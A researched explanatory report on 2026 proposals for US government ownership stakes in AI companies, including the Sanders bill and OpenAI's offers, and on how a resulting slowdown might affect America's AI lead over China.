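# Government Ownership of AI Companies and the Technology Race Between the United States and Its Rivals

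## Forms of government ownership and the proposals for US AI companies

Government ownership of AI companies means that a state, or a fund the state controls, holds some of their shares. In 2026 the White House, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont each proposed a version of this for the United States. Critics argued that state ownership, or even the fear of it, would hold back the companies that train the most capable general models ("frontier AI") and give China the lead.

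The effect of "a government stake" is hard to judge in general because the term covers both a fund that owns 2% of a company and never votes and a government department that appoints the managers. There is no reason to expect the same effect from both, so it helps to ask what powers a stake gives the government.

### What a stake can carry

Cash-flow rights are an owner's claim on a company's profits and on the value of its shares. Control rights are an owner's power over the company's decisions, through votes, board seats or vetoes. An ordinary share carries some of each, but companies can issue shares that carry more of one than the other. Meta and Alphabet, for example, have a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives their founders a much larger share of the votes than of the profits.

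A stake can also give a company new cash to spend on chips and staff if the government buys newly issued shares. The company gets no cash if the government buys shares from an existing owner or receives them as a gift or a tax.

If a company worth $95 billion sells the government $5 billion of new shares, the company is then worth $100 billion, the government owns 5% of it, and the old shareholders still hold $95 billion. If the company instead gives the government the same 5%, it is still worth $95 billion, and the old shareholders are left with $90.25 billion. Both cases involve dilution (the fall in existing owners' share of a company when it issues new shares), but only the gift costs the old shareholders money. This assumes that the government pays a fair price and that its ownership doesn't change what people expect of the company, which is the point in dispute.

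### From a silent fund to nationalization

The mildest form of government ownership is a non-voting stake held by a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public. The stake entitles the fund to a share of the company's payouts but gives it no control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for something close to this. The government would take small stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and hold them in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any board seats would go to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. The usual American model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has saved the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976. According to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, it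 now holds $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

A golden share, by contrast, is a small or symbolic holding that gives the government a veto over certain named decisions but almost no claim on profits. The federal government has one in U.S. Steel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the government made it a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel.

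A voting minority stake gives the government both a financial interest and some control. How much control depends on who else owns the company. A 5% voting stake gives little influence if a founder holds a majority of the votes, but more if ownership is spread among many shareholders. With 50% of the votes, the government can block any ordinary shareholder resolution and needs the support of only one small shareholder to pass one. Nationalization goes further, with the state taking all or most of the company and the power to run it.

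Some writers use "nationalization" much more loosely. Kalash says it begins with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and by that definition it "has already begun". Governments do often acquire influence gradually, but this definition covers nearly every tool a government has, which makes a claim such as "nationalization would slow the laboratories" almost impossible to test.

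The government can also steer a company without owning any of it. As a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts. Export law lets it block a sale or a foreign user's access to a model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of their other business. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports two examples from June 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended access to its most advanced systems because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government, which owned no shares in either company, lifted the curbs on Anthropic on June 30. It has even obtained something like cash-flow rights without ownership. The Congressional Research Service notes that the chip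 designers Nvidia and AMD reportedly got permission to export after agreeing to share revenue with the government.

AI laboratories are already considerably exposed to politics, so anyone who argues that government ownership would slow them through political exposure has to say how much exposure it would add.

### OpenAI's paper and the White House talks

The federal government was already buying shares in other companies before anyone proposed that it own part of the AI companies. Schena counts 30 federal deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, in defense, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals. The best known is the stake in the chipmaker Intel. In many of these deals, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, the government took shares in return for money that Congress had meant to provide without taking ownership, so it is debatable how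 much of the money was new to the companies. President Trump also ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration has made little progress on it.

The first AI proposal came from the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas that ranged from taxes on robots to a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). One idea was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no money in financial markets, a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns to them directly. OpenAI's page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them. By June 9 the company had received more than 400 responses and closed its inbox.

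OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching government ownership to administration officials since early 2025, according to reports cited by Nolan (2026) in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*. On June 5, Trump took up the idea in public, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. He also said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on certain economic issues.

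Trump had in mind a voluntary plan in which companies would donate a small portion of their shares, which people in the industry put at between 1% and 5%, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion at the time, so its donation would have been worth roughly $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion. Nolan points out that giving shares away before a stock market listing costs a company relatively little and earns it considerable political goodwill.

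The day after Trump spoke, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for the proposal. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, told Nolan that the administration would probably need authorization from Congress or have to route the shares through a government-affiliated body. Nobody had settled whether the fund would vote its shares. This leaves the proposal's control rights undefined, which is a large gap when assessing how it would affect the technology race.

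Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* on June 22 that Trump was still talking about a stake, and Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support extending its share-buying to AI companies. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, had publicly cautioned against the idea, partly because of what a Democratic administration might do with the shares. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July.

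### The Sanders bill

Sanders's proposal is far more specific. He announced it in a Senate floor speech on June 1, recorded in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and introduced it as S. 4825 on June 18. It would take half of every large US AI company. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, had called for the same share.

Slowing AI down is one of the bill's stated purposes. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". He and his critics agree that public ownership could hold the companies back, but disagree about whether that is a fault.

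Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year. The tax reaches well beyond the frontier laboratories. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies covered are together worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI, valued at $850 billion, would supply about $425 billion, or 6% of the fund. Much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the big technology companies that run data centers.

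**How the transfer works.** A company pays the tax in newly issued shares and gets no cash for them. To give the fund a fraction *s* of its shares, a company that starts with *N* shares must issue *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*) new ones. A 5% stake requires about one new share for every nineteen existing ones, and a 50% stake requires doubling the share count. The new shares must also match the existing ones class by class. With a 50% stake, if the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each, the fund gets as many of those as the founders have. A founder with 60% of the votes would then be left with 30%.

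After the first transfer, whenever a covered company issues more shares, it must issue an equal number to the fund. The text expressly includes shares issued as staff pay, and it counts options and restricted stock when employees receive the actual shares, even if the company promised them years before. To give an engineer 1,000 shares, the company has to create 2,000. Outside investors who buy new shares face the same dilution, which lowers the price they will be willing to pay.

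Avoiding the tax would be difficult. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned most of the new company, or if its management and much of its business stayed in the United States.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would vote the shares. The president would appoint the members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not hold a financial interest in a covered company, or work for one in the two years before their appointment or the five years after they leave. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House the other three. The press release describes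 the lists as bipartisan, although both leaders head a majority party. The text does limit each party to four commissioners.

The commission would have to manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list omits growth, technical progress and staying ahead of other countries, though one seat is reserved for someone who represents public safety or national security. The commission would fill as many board seats as its shares allowed. The directors it chose would have a duty to advance those five goals, and the bill protects them from legal challenge when they do so at the expense of the company's financial interests, for which a director could ordinarily expect a shareholder lawsuit.

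The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, so the bill does not set up a merger of the laboratories. The commission must publish its voting record every quarter. It also may not spend the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, which partly addresses the concern that state ownership creates an expectation of bailouts.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. It is unclear where the cash would come from, because the fund would consist of shares, many of them in loss-making companies, and under the bill no payout can require selling them. Fortune (2026) reported that when Sanders was asked what would happen if the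 companies remained unprofitable, he answered, "We will see what happens." He added that the public could not lose because it would be getting the shares without buying them.

That is right about the purchase price, but a promise of $1,000 per person would put pressure on the companies to pay dividends, which would leave them less money to spend on the next model. Even cash-flow rights alone could therefore slow a company down, if the claim is large enough and voters come to rely on it.

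**Separation.** Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to split them. After that, the AI company could not run, finance, share directors with or enter a joint venture with any other kind of business, and a company engaged in other business could not hold it. This would cut Alphabet's AI work off from the advertising income that pays for much of it. The bill does not define "held", and read literally, the clause might also force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI. Separation has had less attention than the 50% figure, but it arguably matters as much to the pace of research, because it could take away a laboratory's main source of money, which a transfer of shares would not do.

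The bill has little prospect of passing. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In mid-August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and the bill's June 18 referral to the Senate Finance Committee as the last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

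### The 5% offer

Altman asked to meet Sanders in June, and the two talked for nearly an hour. According to Fortune, Altman told him that he agreed the public should have equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI had also proposed that other American AI companies do the same, with the shares going to a US sovereign fund. The Financial Times report relied on two people familiar with the talks, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Neither OpenAI nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

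An estimate in The Fulcrum puts the combined holdings at around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all joined. It is doubtful that they would. Trump's June announcement caught Anthropic off guard, according to the Financial Times, and the company and the White House had still not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But Anthropic does not oppose the principle. It has listed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas, and Sanders's bill cites it in its findings as a supporter of such a fund.

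A 5% gift would be a one-time loss to existing shareholders of a twentieth of their holdings. On its own, it would give the government very little power to slow the companies down. Several commentators worry that a government stake would instead lead the state to favor the companies. Axios calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and observes that an owner with that much at stake has a financial reason to help the company grow. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, objects to public ownership, even in Sanders's version, because it entangles the public interest with the companies' profits and valuations. Kalash fears that a state with shares in an AI company would become slower to investigate it or to enforce competition law against it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*,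 suggests that the companies may want a government shareholder as insurance against both regulation and Chinese competition.

If they are right, a small passive stake might well speed up American AI by making the government a more lenient regulator. That would not recommend the stake to someone who worries about safety or monopoly, but it would weaken the claim that any government stake gives China the lead.

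### The legal question and public opinion

The Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, reviewed the proposals on August 28. It takes no position on whether a government stake would slow the industry, but lists international competitiveness and incentives for innovation among the issues legislators may want to consider. It warns that the companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of S. 4825, but does not name the grounds. The most likely ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. That may be why the drafters framed the transfer as an excise tax, but it is unclear whether courts would accept a tax of half a company, payable only in its own shares. Voluntary donations would avoid most of this problem.

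The public seems to like the idea of a public stake in AI companies, at least when a pollster describes it briefly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 69% in the half of the sample whose question attributed the proposal to "a Senator" and 64% in the half whose question named Sanders. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and about 4 for each half, so the difference could be chance. Republicans were more divided than Democrats. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans supported the anonymous version and 48% supported the one naming Sanders, while 82% of Democrats supported the anonymous version.

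These numbers probably overstate how firm the support is. Respondents had to choose between support and opposition. On three other questions in the same survey, where they could say they weren't sure or didn't know enough, between 33% and 56% did. The question also didn't mention the board seats, the forced separation, or any possible cost to the industry.

The survey found that 25% of respondents were very concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, and 35% were not concerned at all. Of the six dangers listed, this one worried respondents the least. By comparison, 47% were very concerned about job loss.

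None of the four proposals commits new money to a company, unlike most of the deals Washington has made with chipmakers and mining firms. The proposals differ mainly in how much they would take from existing shareholders and whether they would give the government control.

| Proposal | Cash-flow rights | Control rights | New money for the company | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Yes, size not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Discussion paper; OpenAI closed its call for responses by June 9 |
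| White House talks (June 2026) | Small; industry estimates of 1–5% | Undecided | None; companies would donate shares | No details released as of July |
| Sanders bill, S. 4825 (June 18, 2026) | 50%, plus a matching share for each one issued later | Half the votes in every share class, and board seats with a duty to public goals | None; separation may also cut off money from parent companies | In the Senate Finance Committee with one sponsor in mid-August; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
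| OpenAI's reported offer (July 2026) | 5%, with rivals asked to match it | Not specified | None; the shares would be a gift | Reported by the Financial Times; no agreement announced at the time |

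## How a slowdown changes the US lead over China

Critics who say that government ownership would let China win the AI race assume that a slower United States would soon lose its lead. Whether that assumption holds depends on the size of the lead, how much the American laboratories slowed down, and whether Chinese progress slowed too. Estimates of the lead made in 2026 range from two months to more than two years, mostly because people measure different things.

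### The lead in model capability

A lead in months is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. Nobody can observe that in advance, so evaluators estimate it by finding an older American model that performs about as well as the newest Chinese one and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between US and Chinese models with an index that combines many tests into one scale. By its count, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and up to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

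The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the capability of AI models with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assigns each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, choosing the values that best fit the test results if the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)). A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

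In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. DeepSeek's model scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

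DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, and they differ from CAISI's figure because of the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and so hardly neutral, but its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

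The gap has probably narrowed since. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking tasks as one from February. That is a lag of roughly six months overall and four in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes those figures and adds that the gap is somewhat longer on extended, multi-step attacks. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models from January 2026. This is a fair guide to the Chinese lag because the best open-weight models are mostly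 Chinese.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), soon gave reason to doubt this. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most cyber-capable American models completed 28.5. But the institutes tested only cyber skills and called the results preliminary, so they don't show how far behind Kimi K3 was overall.

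By autumn the cyber gap looked small again. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

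Converting scores into months takes some judgment. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom scores exactly the same as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 lists three ways to handle this. An evaluator can count from the American model just above, count from the one just below, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them. The British institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November. The lag is about eight months counting from GPT-5 and about five counting from Claude Opus 4.5.

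Even the smooth-line method can mislead when progress is uneven. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

Many news reports instead give the gap as a percentage. The Stanford AI Index called it "effectively closed" when the best American model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months. When two models answer almost every question on a test correctly,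 their scores will be close even if one model is far stronger, as happened in CAISI's mathematics tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro came within four points of GPT-5.5 every time.

A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in 2026 is four to eight months, with the lower half of that range more likely by the end of the year. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so it understates the lead of a laboratory that keeps its best model private. When the government delays a release, as it did with GPT-5.6 in June, the measured lead shrinks even if research continues at full speed.

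### Computing capacity and use

The American lead in computing is much longer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan, 2026).

Analysts compare data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. In a November 2026 comparison, Epoch AI put Horinger at only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. That implies a capacity of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

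Unlike the percentage gaps in test scores, this gap can be converted into time. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Going from 7% to 100% takes 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months. The same lag appears in the history of the record, which a Google site held with about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 27 months before the Horinger estimate. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. An American site had passed that by February 2025, so on this measure the lag would grow to about three years.

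One site does not represent a whole country, and Chinese laboratories also rent capacity abroad and use smuggled chips. But projections of chip supply also put China far behind. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. American export policy could narrow this gap faster than Huawei can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

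China may well be ahead in the use of AI by some measures. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The House committees found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, though they add that much of this use is hard to track.

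Downloads are a poor measure of total use because most of the best American models can't be downloaded. Customers pay for them by subscription or by usage, and American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Comparing the two economies would require knowing how many firms in each country use AI and what they gain from it, but no source here provides either figure.

These measures respond differently to trouble at a frontier laboratory. If investors put in less money, computing capacity falls behind first and capability later. Hospitals and factories could go on adopting existing models for years. The lead in capability is the relevant measure for the claim about ownership and the race.

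### Lasting slowdowns and one-off delays

Suppose the United States and China have been advancing at the same pace, so the US lead is steady. Then the American pace falls to a fraction *s* of what it was, while the Chinese pace stays the same. Each year, China makes 12 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the United States makes 12*s* months. The lead shrinks by 12(1 − *s*) months a year.

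A 10% slowdown (*s* = 0.9) would shrink the US lead by 1.2 months a year. An 8-month lead would then last about 6.7 years, and a 5-month lead, which is closer to the more recent estimates, would last about 4.2 years. With a 50% slowdown, an 8-month lead would last 16 months.

If a one-off delay, such as a lawsuit or reorganization, holds up a laboratory's work for two months and the laboratory then returns to its old pace, the lead drops from eight months to six and stays there. A lasting 10% slowdown takes 20 months to reduce the lead by the same amount, but the lead then keeps shrinking. So the critics' case is much stronger if ownership permanently raises the cost of capital or drives away researchers than if it causes a few months of legal confusion.

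The US lead may not have been steady to begin with. If the British institute's cyber estimates hold for AI in general, the midpoint of the gap fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. At that rate, the remaining lead would vanish in 2.2 years even without a slowdown. A 10% slowdown would bring that date forward by about nine months. The slowdown from government ownership would then account for less than a third of the narrowing.

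In the calculation so far, Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If a share *c* of it depends on copying American work, that share slows to the American pace, *s*, and China's overall pace becomes (1 − *c*) + *cs*. This exceeds the American pace by (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), so the US loses 12(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) months of its lead each year.

| US pace (*s*) | Loss per year, no copying | How long 8 months lasts | Loss per year, half copied (*c* = 0.5) | How long 8 months lasts |
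|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 months | 6.7 years | 0.6 months | 13.3 years |
| 75% | 3 months | 2.7 years | 1.5 months | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 1.3 years | 3 months | 2.7 years |

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but China has less to copy as the gap closes. If China's gain from copying is instead proportional to the size of the lead, the lead need not run out. As long as *c* starts out larger than 1 − *s*, the lead settles at a fraction 1 − (1 − *s*)/*c* of its old size. With a 10% slowdown and half of Chinese progress initially copied, an 8-month lead would level off at 6.4 months of progress, measured at the old American pace. If only a twentieth were initially copied, China would still catch up.

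If followers learn from leaders, the US lead over China should level off, and Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023 is consistent with that. It is also consistent with the two countries advancing independently at the same speed. Because both explanations fit the history of the gap, estimating the size of *c* requires other evidence.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American work

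The best documented channel is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than working out how to produce those answers from scratch. American companies restrict distillation in their terms of service, but according to the House committees, major Chinese developers got around the limits with fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies. The committees conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

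Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs, partly to make up for scarce chips. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it does not show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

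Kimi K3's results are a more indirect clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that they support White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. A distilled model might well be strong at ordinary tasks and weak at hacking, because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves few hacking answers to copy. But a lab that put its limited computing power into other skills would produce the same pattern.

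Chan told Congress that distillation is serious but does not fully explain China's progress. In Chan's view, distillation can improve a model only so much, and Chinese laboratories have published original work that American researchers respect. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the computing a model needs to process long texts, and Zhipu has adopted it. Analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit efficiency for part of the narrowing gap.

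This evidence rules out values of *c* near zero or one, but little else. A 10% American slowdown would reduce the US lead by 0.9 months a year if *c* were a quarter, and by 0.3 months a year if it were three quarters.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. Only what depends on the pace of the American laboratories belongs in *c*. This excludes smuggled chips, because an Nvidia chip is just as useful to DeepSeek if OpenAI slows down. However, the Sanders bill would also cover chipmakers, and if government ownership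 slowed them too, smuggled chips would belong in *c*.

Chinese developers that are eight months behind can keep learning from models that American laboratories have already released, so a US slowdown would not affect them immediately. In the first months, the loss would be closer to 12(1 − *s*), the loss expected without any copying.

Stopping distillation would slow China and so lengthen the US lead. It would also lower *c*, so any later American slowdown would shorten the lead by more. A government that protected its laboratories' work would therefore have more reason to worry about slowing them down.

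Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). This helps American companies sell AI more cheaply but does little for the frontier laboratories, which have few stronger models to learn from.

### Races with a state-owned competitor

The analysis above assumes a slowdown. In economists' standard models of research races, a state-owned competitor chooses to move more slowly, for a reason unrelated to bureaucracy.

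In *Regulating Innovative Activity* (1993), Flavio Delbono and Vincenzo Denicolò model two firms racing for one innovation. The more a firm spends, the more likely it is to finish first, and the winner takes the whole prize. A private firm maximizes its own expected profit, while a public firm maximizes social welfare, which is the innovation's value to society minus what both firms spend.

Two private firms racing for an innovation spend too much, because each counts the prize it might win but ignores the other firm's loss. If one firm is public, it spends less because it does not care who wins. Its private rival then faces less pressure and spends less too. The innovation arrives later, and society is better off because it wastes less on the race.

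An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. The innovation is worth 1 to both the winner and society, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A firm must spend *h*²/2 a year to achieve an annual success rate of *h*. Two private firms would each choose a rate of about 0.70, and the innovation would arrive after 8.6 months on average. If the state takes over one of them, that firm's rate drops to 0.32 and its rival's to 0.59. The average wait grows to 13.2 months, while total annual spending falls by more than half.

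The state-owned firm would spend more if the innovation were worth much more to society than to the winner. In this example, the innovation would have to be worth about five and a half times as much to society as to the winner before the state-owned firm spent as much as a private one.

The result assumes that the public firm values a rival's win as much as its own. That assumption is reasonable when both firms are in the same country. In a race with China, an American government that cared only about American welfare would put no value on a Chinese victory. Its firm would then face the same calculation as a private one and, in the example, return to a success rate of 0.70. If the government saw a Chinese victory as a serious loss, it would spend more than a private firm would, and nationalization would speed up the race.

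Government ownership could still lead to restraint among American laboratories, because the government would not care which of them won. It would see some of their spending on overtaking each other as waste. Whether cutting that spending would slow the United States relative to China depends on how much of it also produces progress that another American laboratory would not have made anyway.

In *R&D Competition between Public and Private Sectors* (2006), Ikuo Ishibashi and Toshihiro Matsumura let each competitor choose the size of the innovation as well as how much to spend. A bigger advance takes longer to reach for the same money. The private firms again maximize profit, and a public institution maximizes social welfare. Because a private firm wants to avoid coming second, it has a reason to choose a smaller advance that it can finish sooner, and to spend heavily on it. If winning is worth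 as much to a firm as to society, a public institution loses less by coming second, so it can aim for a bigger advance, spend less, and take longer.

A state-owned AI laboratory with the patience of a public institution would release fewer models and work on more ambitious ones. Comparisons usually count the months between releases, so the laboratory would look slow until one of its ambitious projects succeeded. But public institutions are patient partly because they are indifferent to who wins, so an American state laboratory would lose much of that patience in a race with China.

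Other assumptions also fit AI badly. In both economic models, the race ends when someone wins, and the winner keeps the prize. But AI laboratories release one model after another, and their rivals learn from each of them. A laboratory can also sell a modest new model to fund work on a more ambitious one, so it does not have to choose between them as firms do in Ishibashi and Matsumura's model.

Both models also assume that the state maximizes welfare and that its researchers are as productive as anyone else's. Critics of government ownership expect politicians to pursue other goals and good staff to leave, and the models cannot test these objections because they assume the opposite. The models also do not apply to a silent 5% stake, because it gives the government no say in how much a laboratory spends.

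## How the threat of a government stake raises the cost of investment

A government stake can slow a laboratory even if the government never gives it an order. Investors who fear losing part of their money will invest less or demand a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. The effect is larger for laboratories that need more outside money.

### Why the laboratories need outside money

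Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has published the most detailed recent figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes a November 10 filing that lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts may require payment for capacity that Anthropic does not use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments not included in the stated total.

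Anthropic's revenue doesn't yet cover these bills. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due over the next 12 months, and the company must also pay its staff.

But Anthropic is not short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at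 $1.5 trillion, so the shares sold came to about 5.4% of the company. If investors had valued it at half as much, Anthropic would have had to sell 10.8% to raise the same sum.

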